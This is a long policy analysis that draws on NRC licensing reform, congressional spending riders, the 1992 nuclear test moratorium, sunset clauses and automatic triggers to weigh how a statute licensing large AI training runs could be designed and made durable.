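*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump's order to overhaul the NRC, blames the regulator for the decline in building. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered service. These figures go by the date of approval to build, so the post-1978 figure leaves out the many plants that companies started earlier and the NRC allowed to open in the 1980s. The figures also do not measure demand for reactors.

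Licensing had slowed well before the NRC existed. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, as the AEC's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half. The 1971 court ruling then added about two years to pending applications. Utilities were ordering fewer reactors even before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and the costs of labour and borrowing had risen. They placed no orders between 1978 and the 2000s.

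Regulation did add to the cost. New cooling rules in the 1970s closed one plant and forced redesigns at others. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence. The second, still under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took 13. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the extra time was due to new safety rules, because many utilities also slowed their projects when demand weakened.

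The 2000s are a better test. Companies expected a nuclear revival, and by 2010 they had applied to build 28 reactors. The NRC's budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff from 3,100 to more than 4,000. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 reactors. Companies started building four and finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than twice the original estimate. They never started the other ten, mainly because cheap shale gas and weak demand had made nuclear power a bad investment. Regulation contributed to Vogtle's problems, since the builders needed NRC approval for 180 design changes, but it cannot explain why companies did not build reactors that were already licensed.

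For decades, few companies sought to build reactors, so the licensing system faced little pressure to approve them. Limits on AI would face such pressure from the start, because developers already want larger training runs and can pay for them.

### How the policy turned

Both parties supported nuclear power when demand for it returned. A law passed in January 2019 required the NRC to write licensing rules suited to new reactor designs. The NRC finished them seven years later, on 30 March 2026. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that its work should not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily, and to charge developers of advanced reactors less. In 2025 these developers paid $148 per hour of staff time, less than half the normal rate.

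President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months and to cut staff outside reactor licensing. The order also requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. It enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the agency, which bills applicants by the hour, may collect for each review. An administration fact sheet says decisions on keeping an existing reactor running must be made within 12 months. The NRC was legally independent, but it told ExchangeMonitor (2025), in *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months*, that it would comply with White House directives.

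Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Trump had first appointed him in 2020, and Biden had made him chairman. The White House gave no cause, though the statute required one and the Supreme Court did not end that kind of protection until a year later. The other commissioners now knew that they could be dismissed too. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, warned that the dismissal could undermine public trust in it.

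The effects reached the agency's daily work. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the NRC stopped normal operations but continued essential safety work and some tasks under the president's order, according to a notice on its website. In February 2026 it began a reorganisation that included a new office for advanced reactors. By July it had started more than 25 new rules, working with a staff member from the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting team. One proposal ran to 553 pages, and Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, judged that it might be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. That month the NRC also proposed replacing the open-ended duty to reduce radiation doses.

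It completed several rules in the autumn:

- **Test data, 22 October.** Companies may support an application with results from reactors that the energy or defence departments have tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major reactor rule finished under the order. The NRC had proposed it only in April.
- **Hearings, 30 October.** Most disputes over a licence should end within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). They had often taken several.
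- **Expert review, 12 November.** The panel that questioned the Detroit reactor will concentrate on new designs and serious safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role* (2026).

These changes are not necessarily reckless. The hearing rule does not change the safety standards for a licence, and Longstreth and colleagues had themselves recommended a narrower role for the expert panel. Reviews had also begun to speed up before the order. In November 2024, under Biden, the NRC approved the Hermes 2 test reactor ahead of schedule. Since then it has reviewed an application for a construction permit from TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, in 18 months instead of the planned 27.

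Trump was also pushing in a direction that Congress had already chosen, so the episode does not show what would happen if a president tried to reverse a policy that Congress still supported. It does show that a president can change deadlines, fees, staffing and the commission's membership without a new statute. The provisions that Congress enacted in 1957 have been harder to remove. The expert panel still exists, and a reactor still needs a hearing even if nobody objects, though since 2024 the NRC has held such hearings entirely on paper.

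The fee caps would be especially useful to a president who wanted to weaken the licence statute, because they make a careful review expensive for the agency, even though they do not grant a licence when time runs out. The statute could provide that a missed deadline never counts as approval, and that the regulator can charge developers the full cost of a review however long it takes.

White House review also gives outsiders less warning. The NRC used to publish draft rules and revise them before formally proposing them. Longstreth and colleagues report that the February 2025 order on independent agencies no longer allows this, and that the public now has just 30 days to comment on a proposal. China could get equally short notice of a weaker AI rule.

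### Comparing nuclear technology with AI

Congress could impose a strict monopoly in 1946 partly because of conditions that do not hold for AI.

| | Nuclear technology in 1946 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical input | Plutonium and enriched uranium, made in a few huge plants | AI chips, made in a few factories but spread across many data centres |
| Owner | The federal government | Mostly private companies |
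| Knowledge | Largely secret | Largely published, with many models free to download |
| Pace | Years to build a reactor | Weeks or months to train a model |

**Physical input.** Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because they are hard to make and large training runs need many of them. But plutonium has few ordinary uses and inspectors can weigh it. The same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed. A bomb also uses up its material, whereas anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The licence statute therefore has to work before and during training, since controlling chips afterwards would be much less effective.

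The government had built the nuclear plants during the war, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took very little private property, and it promised to compensate the few private owners of fissionable material. Taking over the leading AI companies' data centres would cost the government hundreds of billions of dollars. Those companies can also lobby before a bill passes, whereas the nuclear industry had barely formed when Congress created the government monopoly. Licensing private developers, as Congress allowed in 1954, is the more realistic model.

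The 1946 Act made most information about bombs and fissionable material secret unless the AEC released it. Congress cannot impose the same secrecy on AI training methods that researchers around the world already use. Secrecy would also make a bargain with China harder, because Chinese officials would want to see how the regulator made its decisions. The AEC would not tell even Michigan's governor why its own experts doubted a reactor in his state.

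The 1954 Act required one permit to build a reactor and a second licence to run it, which gave the AEC years to settle safety questions during construction. A drafter could split AI licensing in the same way, with one decision before training and another before release. The first decision would have to settle more safety questions than a reactor's construction permit did, because a model, unlike a half-built reactor, can be dangerous before it is finished, and thieves could steal it before the regulator reached the second decision. The regulator would also have to work faster. Eighteen months is a demanding deadline for approving a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a developer may train several generations of models in those 18 months. An AI regulator would need to set most of its safety tests in advance and have engineers ready to apply them within weeks, so staff cuts would weaken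 it faster than they would weaken the NRC.

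## Bans on research and on its funding

Congress has sometimes banned research or weapons work outright instead of appointing a regulator to license it. A ban on conduct makes the activity illegal. A ban on spending stops the government from paying for the activity but lets anyone else pay. A ban on agency action stops officials from taking a particular step, such as reviewing an application, and it affects private companies only where another law requires them to get that agency's approval.

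| Activity | Type of ban | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing anti-satellite missiles | Spending | 1985–1988 | The Air Force cancelled the missile and the ban lapsed |
| Underground nuclear tests | Conduct and spending | 1992–1998 | India tested, which met the law's condition for lifting the ban |
| Developing low-yield nuclear weapons | Conduct | 1993–2003 | Congress repealed it |
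| Research that destroys human embryos | Spending | Since 1996 | Still in force |
| Promoting gun control with injury-research money | Spending | Since 1996 | Still in force, but research money returned in 2020 |
| NASA's cooperation with China | Spending | Since 2011 | Still in force |
| Trials using edited human embryos | Agency action | Since 2015 | Still in force |

### How a yearly rider survives

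The four bans still in force are appropriations riders, conditions in a yearly spending law that forbid using the money for a stated purpose. A rider normally expires with its spending law at the end of the fiscal year, but it survives because the committees that write the next law start from the old text and copy the rider into it. If the new law isn't ready in time, Congress usually passes a stopgap law that continues the old funding under the same conditions.

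Legislators who want to remove a rider have to strike it from the draft and then defend that choice in committee, in both chambers and in the final negotiations, when colleagues mostly want to keep the government open. In 2019 a House subcommittee left out the rider on edited embryos, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

But this protection depends mostly on habit. If congressional leaders agree to omit a rider, 41 senators can keep it only by blocking the whole spending bill. The licence statute, unlike a rider, would not need renewal.

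Congress can also put a permanent ban in a yearly law. Courts presume that a condition in a spending law lasts one year unless the wording clearly extends it. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), the yearly spending law for energy and water projects, contains two conditions that last longer. One restricts the use of money from any Act, in any year, for nuclear tests. The other bars federal studies of charging market prices for government hydroelectric power, unless Congress specifically authorises them.

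### Two bans on research money

The embryo rider, named after Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, forbids spending federal health money on creating human embryos for research or on research that destroys them. Scientists could still use other money. In 1998 a Wisconsin team partly funded by the company Geron isolated the first human embryonic stem cells, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

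Presidents have also applied the rider differently. In 1999 government lawyers concluded that it covers destroying an embryo but not studying cells that somebody else has already taken from one. President George W. Bush then limited federal money to cell lines that existed by 9 August 2001, and President Obama removed that limit in 2009. In 2011 an appeals court let Obama's policy continue by deferring to the government's reading of the rider under *Chevron*, which judges can no longer do.

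Dickey's other rider had more effect than its wording required. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to use injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It also moved $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, the amount spent on gun-injury research the year before, to brain injuries. The text still allowed research on guns, but officials could not tell which findings Congress would treat as advocacy, and nearly all the funding stopped. Dickey later called for the research to resume. Congress has kept the rider, but in 2018 it clarified that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and it provided $25 million for 2020, shared between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health.

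A vague spending ban can restrain people who depend on Congress for next year's budget, but it would not deter an AI developer that funds its own work.

### How a ban on an agency can stop a private clinic

American law forbids testing a new drug or biological treatment on people without first applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2015, a rider has forbidden the FDA to acknowledge any application for research that gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change. A trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects, so this ban alone might have let the research go ahead by default. Congress therefore also required officials to treat such an application as never received.

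The rider stops private clinics from running these trials, whoever pays for them. It also blocks a technique that replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. In 2016 a New York doctor announced a birth after taking an embryo to Mexico for implantation. Britain licenses the technique, and doctors there reported eight births in 2025. Patients who can travel can avoid the American ban, and an AI developer might similarly avoid US limits by renting a data centre abroad.

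No general law requires developers to get federal permission for a training run, so a similar rider on AI would have nothing to block today. Once the licensing statute existed, a rider forbidding the regulator to process applications would pause new training runs that needed a licence for as long as Congress renewed the rider.

### NASA and China

In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a rider that barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allowed it. Later versions permit a project if the agency certifies to Congress in advance that, among other things, it will not pass sensitive technology to China. NASA made such a certification in 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study Chinese Moon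 samples. Wolf left Congress in 2015, but his successors have kept the rider.

The White House office defied the rider almost at once by holding talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel later argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the White House office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Nobody was punished, but Congress cut the White House office's next budget by about a third.

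This rider could hinder an AI bargain, because the same White House office helps make AI policy. Before joining bilateral talks with China on training limits, the office would have to certify to Congress that the talks met the rider's conditions, or argue again that the rider is unconstitutional.

### Two bans on weapons

In September 1985 an American fighter aircraft launched a missile that destroyed an old US satellite. That December Congress forbade spending on further tests against objects in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests in 1983 and did not resume them. The Air Force kept testing in 1986 by aiming the missile's sensor at stars, which the ban's wording allowed. It cancelled the programme in 1988, and Congress let the ban lapse.

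The ban on low-yield nuclear weapons had no such condition. In 1993 Congress barred the Energy Department from research and development that could lead to a new warhead of less than five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban's supporters feared that presidents would be more willing to use a smaller weapon. President George W. Bush's administration argued that the ban discouraged even exploratory research, and a Republican Congress repealed it in November 2003.

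Congress kept some control even then. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Limitation on underground nuclear weapons tests*, the energy secretary still could not begin engineering development of such a weapon unless Congress specifically authorised it. David Hobson, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on energy spending, also got money for new warhead concepts removed from the 2005 budget. Congress did not authorise a low-yield submarine warhead until 2018, when the approval requirement had outlasted the original ban by 15 years. The Navy had deployed the warhead by early 2020.

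### How Congress stopped nuclear testing

The 1992 moratorium on nuclear tests is the closest American precedent for a bargain in which restraint depends on what other countries do. It began in unusually good conditions. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992 (Medalia 2002, *Nuclear Weapons*). Representative Mike Kopetski, a supporter of the moratorium, said that the Soviet collapse had won the deciding votes (Los Angeles Times, *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*). Senator George Mitchell argued that a halt would help President Yeltsin resist Russian officers who wanted to rebuild their arsenal (Los Angeles Times, *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*).

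The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* had opposed even the House's first plan, a one-year halt to nuclear testing, on behalf of President George H. W. Bush's administration. On 3 August the Senate adopted a stricter plan by Mitchell, Mark Hatfield and Jim Exon by 68 votes to 26, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. The House agreed in September by 224 to 151, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But the same bill funded the superconducting super collider, a huge physics project in Texas, and a Republican source told the Los Angeles Times that Bush could not risk vetoing it before the election (*House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*).

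The law had three stages:

1. **October 1992 to June 1993:** The United States could not carry out any underground tests.
2. **July 1993 to September 1996:** It could carry out up to 15 tests, with no more than five in each reporting period. They were mainly for warheads fitted with modern safety features. The president had to send Congress a plan each year and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a joint resolution of disapproval.
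3. **After 30 September 1996:** It could not test at all unless a foreign state tested after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

Long recesses did not count toward the waiting period, so a president could not do what the Treasury did with Rusal and use up the time while members were away. The law also reinforced the ban on conduct with its permanent ban on spending.

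In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), the president objected that American nuclear testing would depend on another country's actions instead of American security needs. He promised to seek a new law permitting a modest number of tests, but lost the election a month later.

### What the condition did

President Clinton used none of the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993 he acknowledged that testing had some benefits for safety and reliability, but decided that resuming would encourage other countries to test. He said that if another country tested, he would prepare to resume and ask Congress for approval. China tested that October, but Clinton did not resume testing and later extended the halt until a treaty banning all tests could take effect. American testing had stopped four years before the third stage began.

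Medalia lists seven Chinese tests between October 1993 and July 1996. None could lift the American ban, because they all came before the cut-off date. China argued that it had tested only 39 times, compared with 1,054 American tests, and needed a few more. It began its own moratorium the day after its last test. American restraint may have encouraged that decision, but China also seems to have first finished the tests it wanted. Chinese officials could similarly ask for time to catch up on AI before they accept a limit.

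In 1996, before the American law reached its final stage, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed an amendment to loosen its limits on nuclear testing. The administration warned that the amendment could derail the test ban treaty talks, according to a letter in the Congressional Record. Congress kept the law's cut-off of 30 September 1996, and the treaty opened for signature six days before it, on 24 September.

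India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed later that month. India's test ended the 1992 prohibition under the law's own terms, after a little more than 19 months in its final form. A test by any foreign country, whether or not it was a rival of the United States, was enough to end the ban, and the law had no provision for restoring it.

The United States nevertheless kept to its moratorium. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and President George W. Bush opposed it too, but neither he nor his successors resumed testing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the moratorium as voluntary.

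Self-interest explains much of this. The government developed computer models and small experiments that do not start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, and the weapons laboratories have repeatedly certified the warheads without full tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that resuming full tests would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has far more data from past tests. Similarly, a mutual limit on training could preserve an American lead in AI, which would make the limit easier to defend in Washington but also make it harder to persuade China to accept it.

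For fiscal 1994, Congress also set aside about $211 million to maintain the Nevada test site and the ability to resume testing there, according to the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*. The law did not define a nuclear test precisely, and in 1995 senators argued over funding for experiments with tiny nuclear yields, as the Congressional Record shows. The United States then adopted a zero-yield standard, which rules out any self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Russia and China may interpret their commitments more loosely.

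### Testing policy since October 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said he did not expect nuclear explosions (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). But in February 2026 a senior State Department official said Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that release nuclear energy (Schneider 2026, *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*). Another official said the United States was ready to match such tests with low-yield tests of its own (AFP 2026, *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests*).

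Congress meanwhile re-enacted the third stage of the 1992 law on 18 December 2025, with the same condition and the same 1996 cut-off (U.S. Code, *Testing of nuclear weapons*, 2025). The ban no longer prohibited anything, because India had already met its condition in 1998, so the clause gave Trump no new power. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that the clause would end the moratorium, pointing to North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017.

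American officials say China carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. Kimball (2026), a long-standing opponent of testing, points out in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that the international monitoring data are inconclusive. Kimball also cites a planning document from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads. The document includes the goal of carrying out Trump's directive before the end of 2028.

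No American nuclear explosion has followed so far. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US nuclear forces, told senators he saw no need for warhead tests (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). In September the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect hidden nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). By October the administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

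### Applying these bans to AI

Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so Congress could end all federal AI funding without affecting the largest training runs. Embryo researchers similarly found other sources of money. The nuclear ban avoided this problem because only the government tested nuclear weapons. To restrict private developers, Congress has to forbid unlicensed training directly.

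A spending ban would still be useful for the government's own projects. The licence clauses drafted earlier say that "no person" may train above the threshold without a licence, and the Supreme Court presumes that "person" does not include the federal government. The Pentagon could argue that it needed no licence. Chinese officials who already suspect that American AI policy serves a military build-up would notice that gap. The statute should name federal agencies and their contractors, and add a permanent spending clause like the one from 1992:

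"No money from this or any other Act, for any fiscal year, may pay for training above the threshold without a licence."

Congressional auditors could then look for violations in agency accounts, though classified programmes would be harder to check.

Opponents could also use a rider against the licence statute. In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law, but an appeals court held in 2016 that, while the rider lasted, prosecutors could not pursue people who fully complied with those state laws. A rider that barred spending to enforce the licence requirement would similarly leave developers free to ignore it. Its sponsors could attach the rider to a bill that keeps the government open.

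The 1992 condition needs changes before it is used in a bargain with China. If a large training run in any foreign country ended the limit, a company in France or the United Arab Emirates could release the United States from its promise to China. The clause should name China, define a breach, and say who decides whether one has happened. India announced its tests, but China might train a model secretly, and a president who wanted to escape the limit could cite intelligence that nobody else had seen.

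China would also have less time to react than if the US resumed nuclear testing. The Congressional Research Service estimates that resuming underground tests would take 24 to 36 months after a president's decision. AI developers would still have their data centres running, so they could start a large training run within weeks.

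## Expiry dates, automatic triggers and scheduled reviews

India's 1998 test ended the American ban on nuclear testing without a vote in Congress, because the law specified an event that would lift the ban. A provision that changes the legal position when a stated event occurs is called an automatic trigger. Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. Both change what happens if Congress does nothing. A scheduled review only requires someone to reconsider the law by a set date, and the law stays in force if nobody acts.

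### The case for temporary laws

Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could govern the next. James Madison replied that people could not plan their affairs if laws kept expiring.

The modern case for temporary laws has more to do with uncertainty. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued that they suit newly recognised risks, because Congress can act on early evidence and decide again when it knows more. Officials who want to keep a power also have to justify it again. Adler and Walker (2020) wanted Congress to reauthorise agencies' powers regularly, since agencies otherwise apply old statutes to problems that Congress never considered when it passed them. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams thought that a temporary law could persuade people to try a policy they expected to dislike, such as a smoking ban. But they also identified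 drawbacks, including less careful drafting and the expense of adjusting twice if the law ends.

A limit on AI fits Gersen's argument well, since nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be. An expiry date also makes a bill easier to pass, because doubters can vote for it without committing themselves permanently.

Kysar (2011) argued in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses give interest groups a reason to lobby and donate again before every deadline, and do not usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Renewal can also become routine, with nobody reconsidering the law. Congress extended the research tax credit, created in 1981, more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. AI developers could afford to fight every renewal of the licence statute, while its supporters would have to organise again each time.

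### A ban that opponents ended by waiting

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had approved the rifle ban by 216 votes to 214, and the ban's sponsors had accepted a ten-year limit to win support.

Republicans took control of Congress that November, and in March 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban. The Senate never took up the repeal, and President Clinton would have vetoed it. By 2004 the ban was about to expire, so opponents only had to block an extension. In March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but the bill's supporters then turned against the bill, and it failed 90 to 8. House leaders never scheduled a vote on an extension, although President George W. Bush had said he would sign one.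 The ban expired on 13 September 2004, and Congress has not restored it.

A permanent ban would probably have survived 2004, because repeal would have needed 60 votes and 52 senators wanted to keep the ban. An expiry date would weaken the licence statute in the same way. If the statute had the 60 supporters imagined earlier, its opponents would have to gain 20 seats to repeal a permanent version, but only one to block a renewal.

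### Laws that lapsed although most of Congress wanted them

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each expiry date gave critics a chance to demand changes. In 2024, a proposal to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

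The next renewal failed. Congress extended Section 702 for ten days in April 2026, as Guariglia (2026) described in *Keep Pushing*, and then for a longer period, but the law expired on 12 June. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026), Democrats opposed another extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the housing regulator who had accused Lisa Cook, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Many of these Democrats supported the law itself, but the dispute over the appointment helped end it. Congress had not restored it by early December, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports disagreement over whether to do so in the defence bill.

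Collection has continued anyway because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A court approved the latest orders in March, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Courts have enforced such a clause before. According to the Brennan Center, when an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under it, and the court made the company comply.

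A similar clause in the licence statute could keep the prohibition in force for a year after the expiry date. That would give China a year's warning and Congress time to repair an accidental lapse. But a deadline with no immediate effect is easier to miss. Demand Progress, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, argued before the lapse that the statute would expire at the deadline but the programme would continue.

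The cyber information-sharing law of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about hacking threats, was less protected against lapsing. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and in September 2025 legislators expected to extend it through a stopgap spending bill. According to *Cyberthreat sharing law expires as government shuts down*, the bill failed over unrelated disputes, so the government shut down and the law lapsed.

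The US government's cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It now expires on 11 December. A ten-year renewal has support from both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants the renewal to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

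The damage has been modest so far. The head of one information-sharing group told Roll Call that existing members had changed their behaviour little, though the uncertainty may have put off new ones. Senator Gary Peters has proposed making the protections retroactive to cover anything companies shared during the gap. A similar fix would not work for the licence statute, because a developer could start a large training run during a six-week lapse and keep the model afterwards.

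### Export controls without a statute

The Export Administration Act of 1979, which let the government restrict sales of sensitive technology, expired in August 1994 because Congress could not agree on a replacement. President Clinton declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress revived the 1979 act in 2000, but it expired again in 2001. Presidents then kept the regulations in force by renewing a national emergency every year until 2018, when Congress passed a new export control law with no expiry date.

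The controls lasted because every president in those 24 years wanted them. Once the statute had lapsed, any of them could have ended most of the controls alone, so the expiry had turned a limit set by statute into one that depended on the president. A president who opposed the licence statute would let it lapse, and even a president who supported it would find the 1977 Act a poor substitute.

These emergencies also show how little a scheduled review may achieve. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires both chambers to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but nobody could force them to meet and there was no penalty if they didn't. Neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until the border wall dispute of 2019.

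### What two renewals cost

Suppose a permanent licence statute has a 3 percent chance of repeal each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is 74 percent (0.97^10). If the statute instead expired in years four and eight unless Congress renewed it, and each renewal had an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of both renewals succeeding would be 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). With the same annual risk of repeal, the statute's chance of surviving ten years would fall to 47 percent (0.64 × 0.74).

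| End of year | Permanent law still in force | Law with renewals in years four and eight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 71% |
| 8 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |

The figures are illustrative, but the result depends mostly on the renewals. Even if each renewal had a 95 percent chance of passing, the law would have only a 67 percent chance of lasting ten years. The calculation also treats the risks as independent. But an election that makes renewal unlikely also makes repeal more likely, so some laws that fail to win renewal would have been repealed anyway, and the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

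A sunset clause can still be worth accepting if it makes the law much easier to pass. With these numbers, the temporary version has to be about 1.6 times as likely to pass as the permanent one to offer a better chance of having a limit in ten years. If the permanent bill had a 40 percent chance of passing, the temporary one would need about 63 percent.

Because China's officials would know the exact date on which the American promise might end, they might prepare to resume training on that date even if renewal was likely.

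### What a trigger may lawfully do

The Supreme Court accepted automatic triggers in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The tariff of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods free of duty, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any exporting country whose own duties on American products he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Act listed the duties that would then apply. Importers argued that Congress had handed its power to the president. The Court held that Congress had made the law itself and had left the president only to determine whether the triggering event had occurred.

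*Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) limits that reasoning. The Court struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items and tax breaks shortly after signing them. It distinguished the 1890 tariff because the event that triggered a suspension happened after Congress passed the tariff, the president had to act once he found that it had happened, and he was carrying out Congress's policy instead of rejecting it. A trigger for the licence statute should meet all three conditions.

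Congress also has to choose who decides whether the event has happened. *Bowsher v. Synar* rules out an official whom only Congress can remove, and after *Slaughter* the choice will usually be someone whom the president can dismiss. Courts provide little check on the decision, since in *United States v. George S. Bush & Co.* (1940), another tariff case, the Supreme Court refused to examine the president's reasons for a finding. A president hostile to the limit can therefore avoid a trigger that tightens it by declining to find that the event has happened, or use a trigger that loosens it by finding that the event has happened when it hasn't. The most reliable triggers are those that need no finding, such as a date, and those that take effect when an official fails to act.

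### Why Congress switched off its own triggers

A lawful trigger may still not last. The 1985 deficit law in *Bowsher* ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the deficit exceeded a yearly target. In 1987 Congress moved the deciding role to the president's budget office but also relaxed the targets, and in 1990 it replaced the system. From 1997, a formula required cuts to Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew too quickly. Congress let one cut happen in 2002, then blocked later cuts 17 times before repealing the formula in 2015.

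In 2011, Congress ordered automatic spending cuts that would take effect if a special committee failed to agree on savings. It made the cuts unpleasant for both parties so that neither would want the committee to fail. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts took effect in 2013. Many Republicans then preferred the cuts to higher taxes, and Congress softened them only through later budget deals.

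An automatic trigger stays in force if the people who support its result have enough votes to block a new law. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to pay doctors less, so bills to stop the automatic cuts passed easily. Congress might also override a clause that halted all advanced training as soon as a test went badly, because even some supporters of the licence statute would vote for an exception. More members would defend a smaller automatic step.

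### How the sanctions on Iran came back

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had to deal with the veto in the UN Security Council, where any permanent member (the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China) can block a resolution. If the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then broke the deal, Russia or China could prevent new ones.

Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, avoided this by making the sanctions return by default. A country in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was significantly failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains. A veto could therefore end the relief but could not stop the sanctions from returning.

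Only a participant in the deal could start the process. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected its claim that it was still a participant. Britain, France and Germany, which had never left, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese attempt to gain six more months failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The three countries had to act before 18 October, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire and end the power to restore sanctions.

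The default outcome restored the sanctions without a working way to monitor violations. The returning resolutions provided for a panel of experts to do this, but the Council has to agree on its members by consensus and never did. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate in September 2026, although 11 members supported it. The sanctions remain in effect, but Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 has expired, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). A trigger in the licence statute that brings back a limit should also restore the money and legal authority for inspectors.

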